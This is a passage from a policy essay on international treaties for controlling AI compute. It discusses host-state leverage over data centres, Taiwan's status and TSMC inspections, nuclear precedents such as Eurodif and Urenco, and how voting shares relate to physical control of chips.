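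A data centre also depends on others in ways a stockpile does not. The production plants proposed in 1946 would have supplied their hosts with energy, but a data centre uses it, so the host could put pressure on the authority without seizing anything, by raising the price of electricity or finding a fault in the cooling system's permit. Other states would have leverage too if the host imported its fuel. A large country with its own power stations would be harder to pressure, though it would still need replacement chips as old ones failed or became outdated.

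More basically, matching a violator may be the wrong aim. In 1946 a state that kept its own plants could hope to deter an attack. The September 2025 draft from If Anyone Builds It treats even one superintelligence built outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, the other four hosts would only make a disaster more likely by racing to train a rival model in 29 days. They would instead need to disable the seized chips within 117 days.

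Equal shares would still help with this, because a host with 200,000 chips would take five times as long to finish the run as one with a million. But equality alone is not enough, since two rivals with half a million chips each would also have equal shares. The best arrangement for this purpose might be many hosts with small shares, each able to inspect the others' chips and switch them off.

### Taiwan

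TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan. A compute authority would need inspectors in TSMC's factories. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China claims it as its own territory, so Taiwan could not simply sign the treaty and accept inspections as the Netherlands could.

Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. They describe Taiwan as outside the NPT but willing to be bound by its principles. However, the government in Taipei ratified the treaty in 1970, the year before Beijing took over China's seat at the UN. The inspections have continued for more than fifty years without settling Taiwan's status.

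American influence was important to this arrangement. Taiwan secretly worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s despite the inspections. In January 1988 a senior official in the programme defected to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved. It could do so because Taiwan depended on American nuclear supplies and military support. A similar arrangement for chips would be backed by some of the same leverage, since TSMC makes chips for American companies and relies on foreign machines and parts.

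However, China would have a much larger role than it has in the nuclear arrangement. Under the November draft, a factory that had stopped for lack of monitoring could restart only when the CTB declared the monitoring acceptable. China could presumably veto that declaration and keep a Taiwanese factory closed. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment between parties would also need the council's consensus. If the same rule applied to Taiwan, TSMC could not buy a new machine from ASML without Beijing's agreement.

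Taiwan's exact status would also matter because the November draft, like the September draft, would deny non-parties potentially dangerous AI chips and factories. If Taiwan remained outside the treaty, its main industry would break this rule unless a special agreement gave Taiwan the same rights as a party. That agreement could also let approved factories keep working unless inspectors found evidence that chips had gone missing. Under that arrangement, China could object but could not close a factory simply by refusing to approve it.

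Forethought tries to avoid the problem by inviting "economic areas" as well as countries to invest, and lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses at the Olympics. But its summary gives votes only to countries. Taiwan might therefore be able to buy shares but not vote, depending on how members interpreted "countries".

The 1946 remedy would be to build factories in more countries, and TSMC has already begun making advanced chips in the United States. Spreading production would make a blockade or invasion of Taiwan less damaging to everyone else. But inspectors would have more factories to watch, and Taiwan may not want to lose an industry that gives other countries a reason to defend it.

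### Can physical control outweigh a vote?

The United States would have one vote of 15 on ISIA's council, or about 7 per cent, but roughly three-quarters of the computing power if the distribution stayed as it was in 2025. Under Forethought's plan it would have 52 per cent of the votes and 50 per cent of the chips. In both cases it could lose an important vote and still control the guards, the electricity and the courts where its chips are located.

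A plant's location can limit what its foreign shareholders get from it. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion for Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France, and acquired shares and a right to about a tenth of its output. After the revolution of 1979, Iran stopped its payments and later asked for its uranium, but France never delivered any. France eventually repaid the loan, with the final settlement in 1991.

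Urenco, founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany at about the same time, is closer to the 1946 plan. It has enrichment plants in all three countries. If one government took over the plant on its territory, the other two could continue with their own. None has tried, though the three are close allies and have had little reason to. Urenco shows that states can share a dangerous industry in this way, but not that the arrangement would restrain rivals.

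A host's power also has limits. A small country that depended on imported chips and foreign engineers might gain a few months' use of a seized data centre but lose access to new technology for years. That prospect would probably deter it if the chips were useful mainly for ordinary business, but would deter it less if the government believed that a few months of training could give it a decisive military advantage.

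The importance of a host's power to switch chips off depends on the authority's purpose. MIRI's authority exists to prevent dangerous training, so the danger is a host that keeps the chips running against the authority's orders. A host that cuts the power only stops more work than necessary. For a joint laboratory such as MAGIC, both would be problems. If its largest training runs needed all five sites from the invented example, each host could stop them by disconnecting one site, and would in effect have a veto that the treaty never gave it. The laboratory could avoid this by planning runs that still worked with one site missing, though they would be somewhat slower.

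Governments would find it easier to decide where new chips go than to move old ones. If the United States held 75 of every 100 chips, and the total then doubled with all the new chips going to other countries, the American share would fall to 37.5 per cent without any chips leaving the country. The CTB would have to approve every transfer, so it could direct new chips to other countries. But the November draft presumes approval for sales within and between parties, which leaves the distribution mostly to the market. The United States could veto a CTB decision to change it. Other governments would therefore have to negotiate a distribution plan before they signed the treaty.
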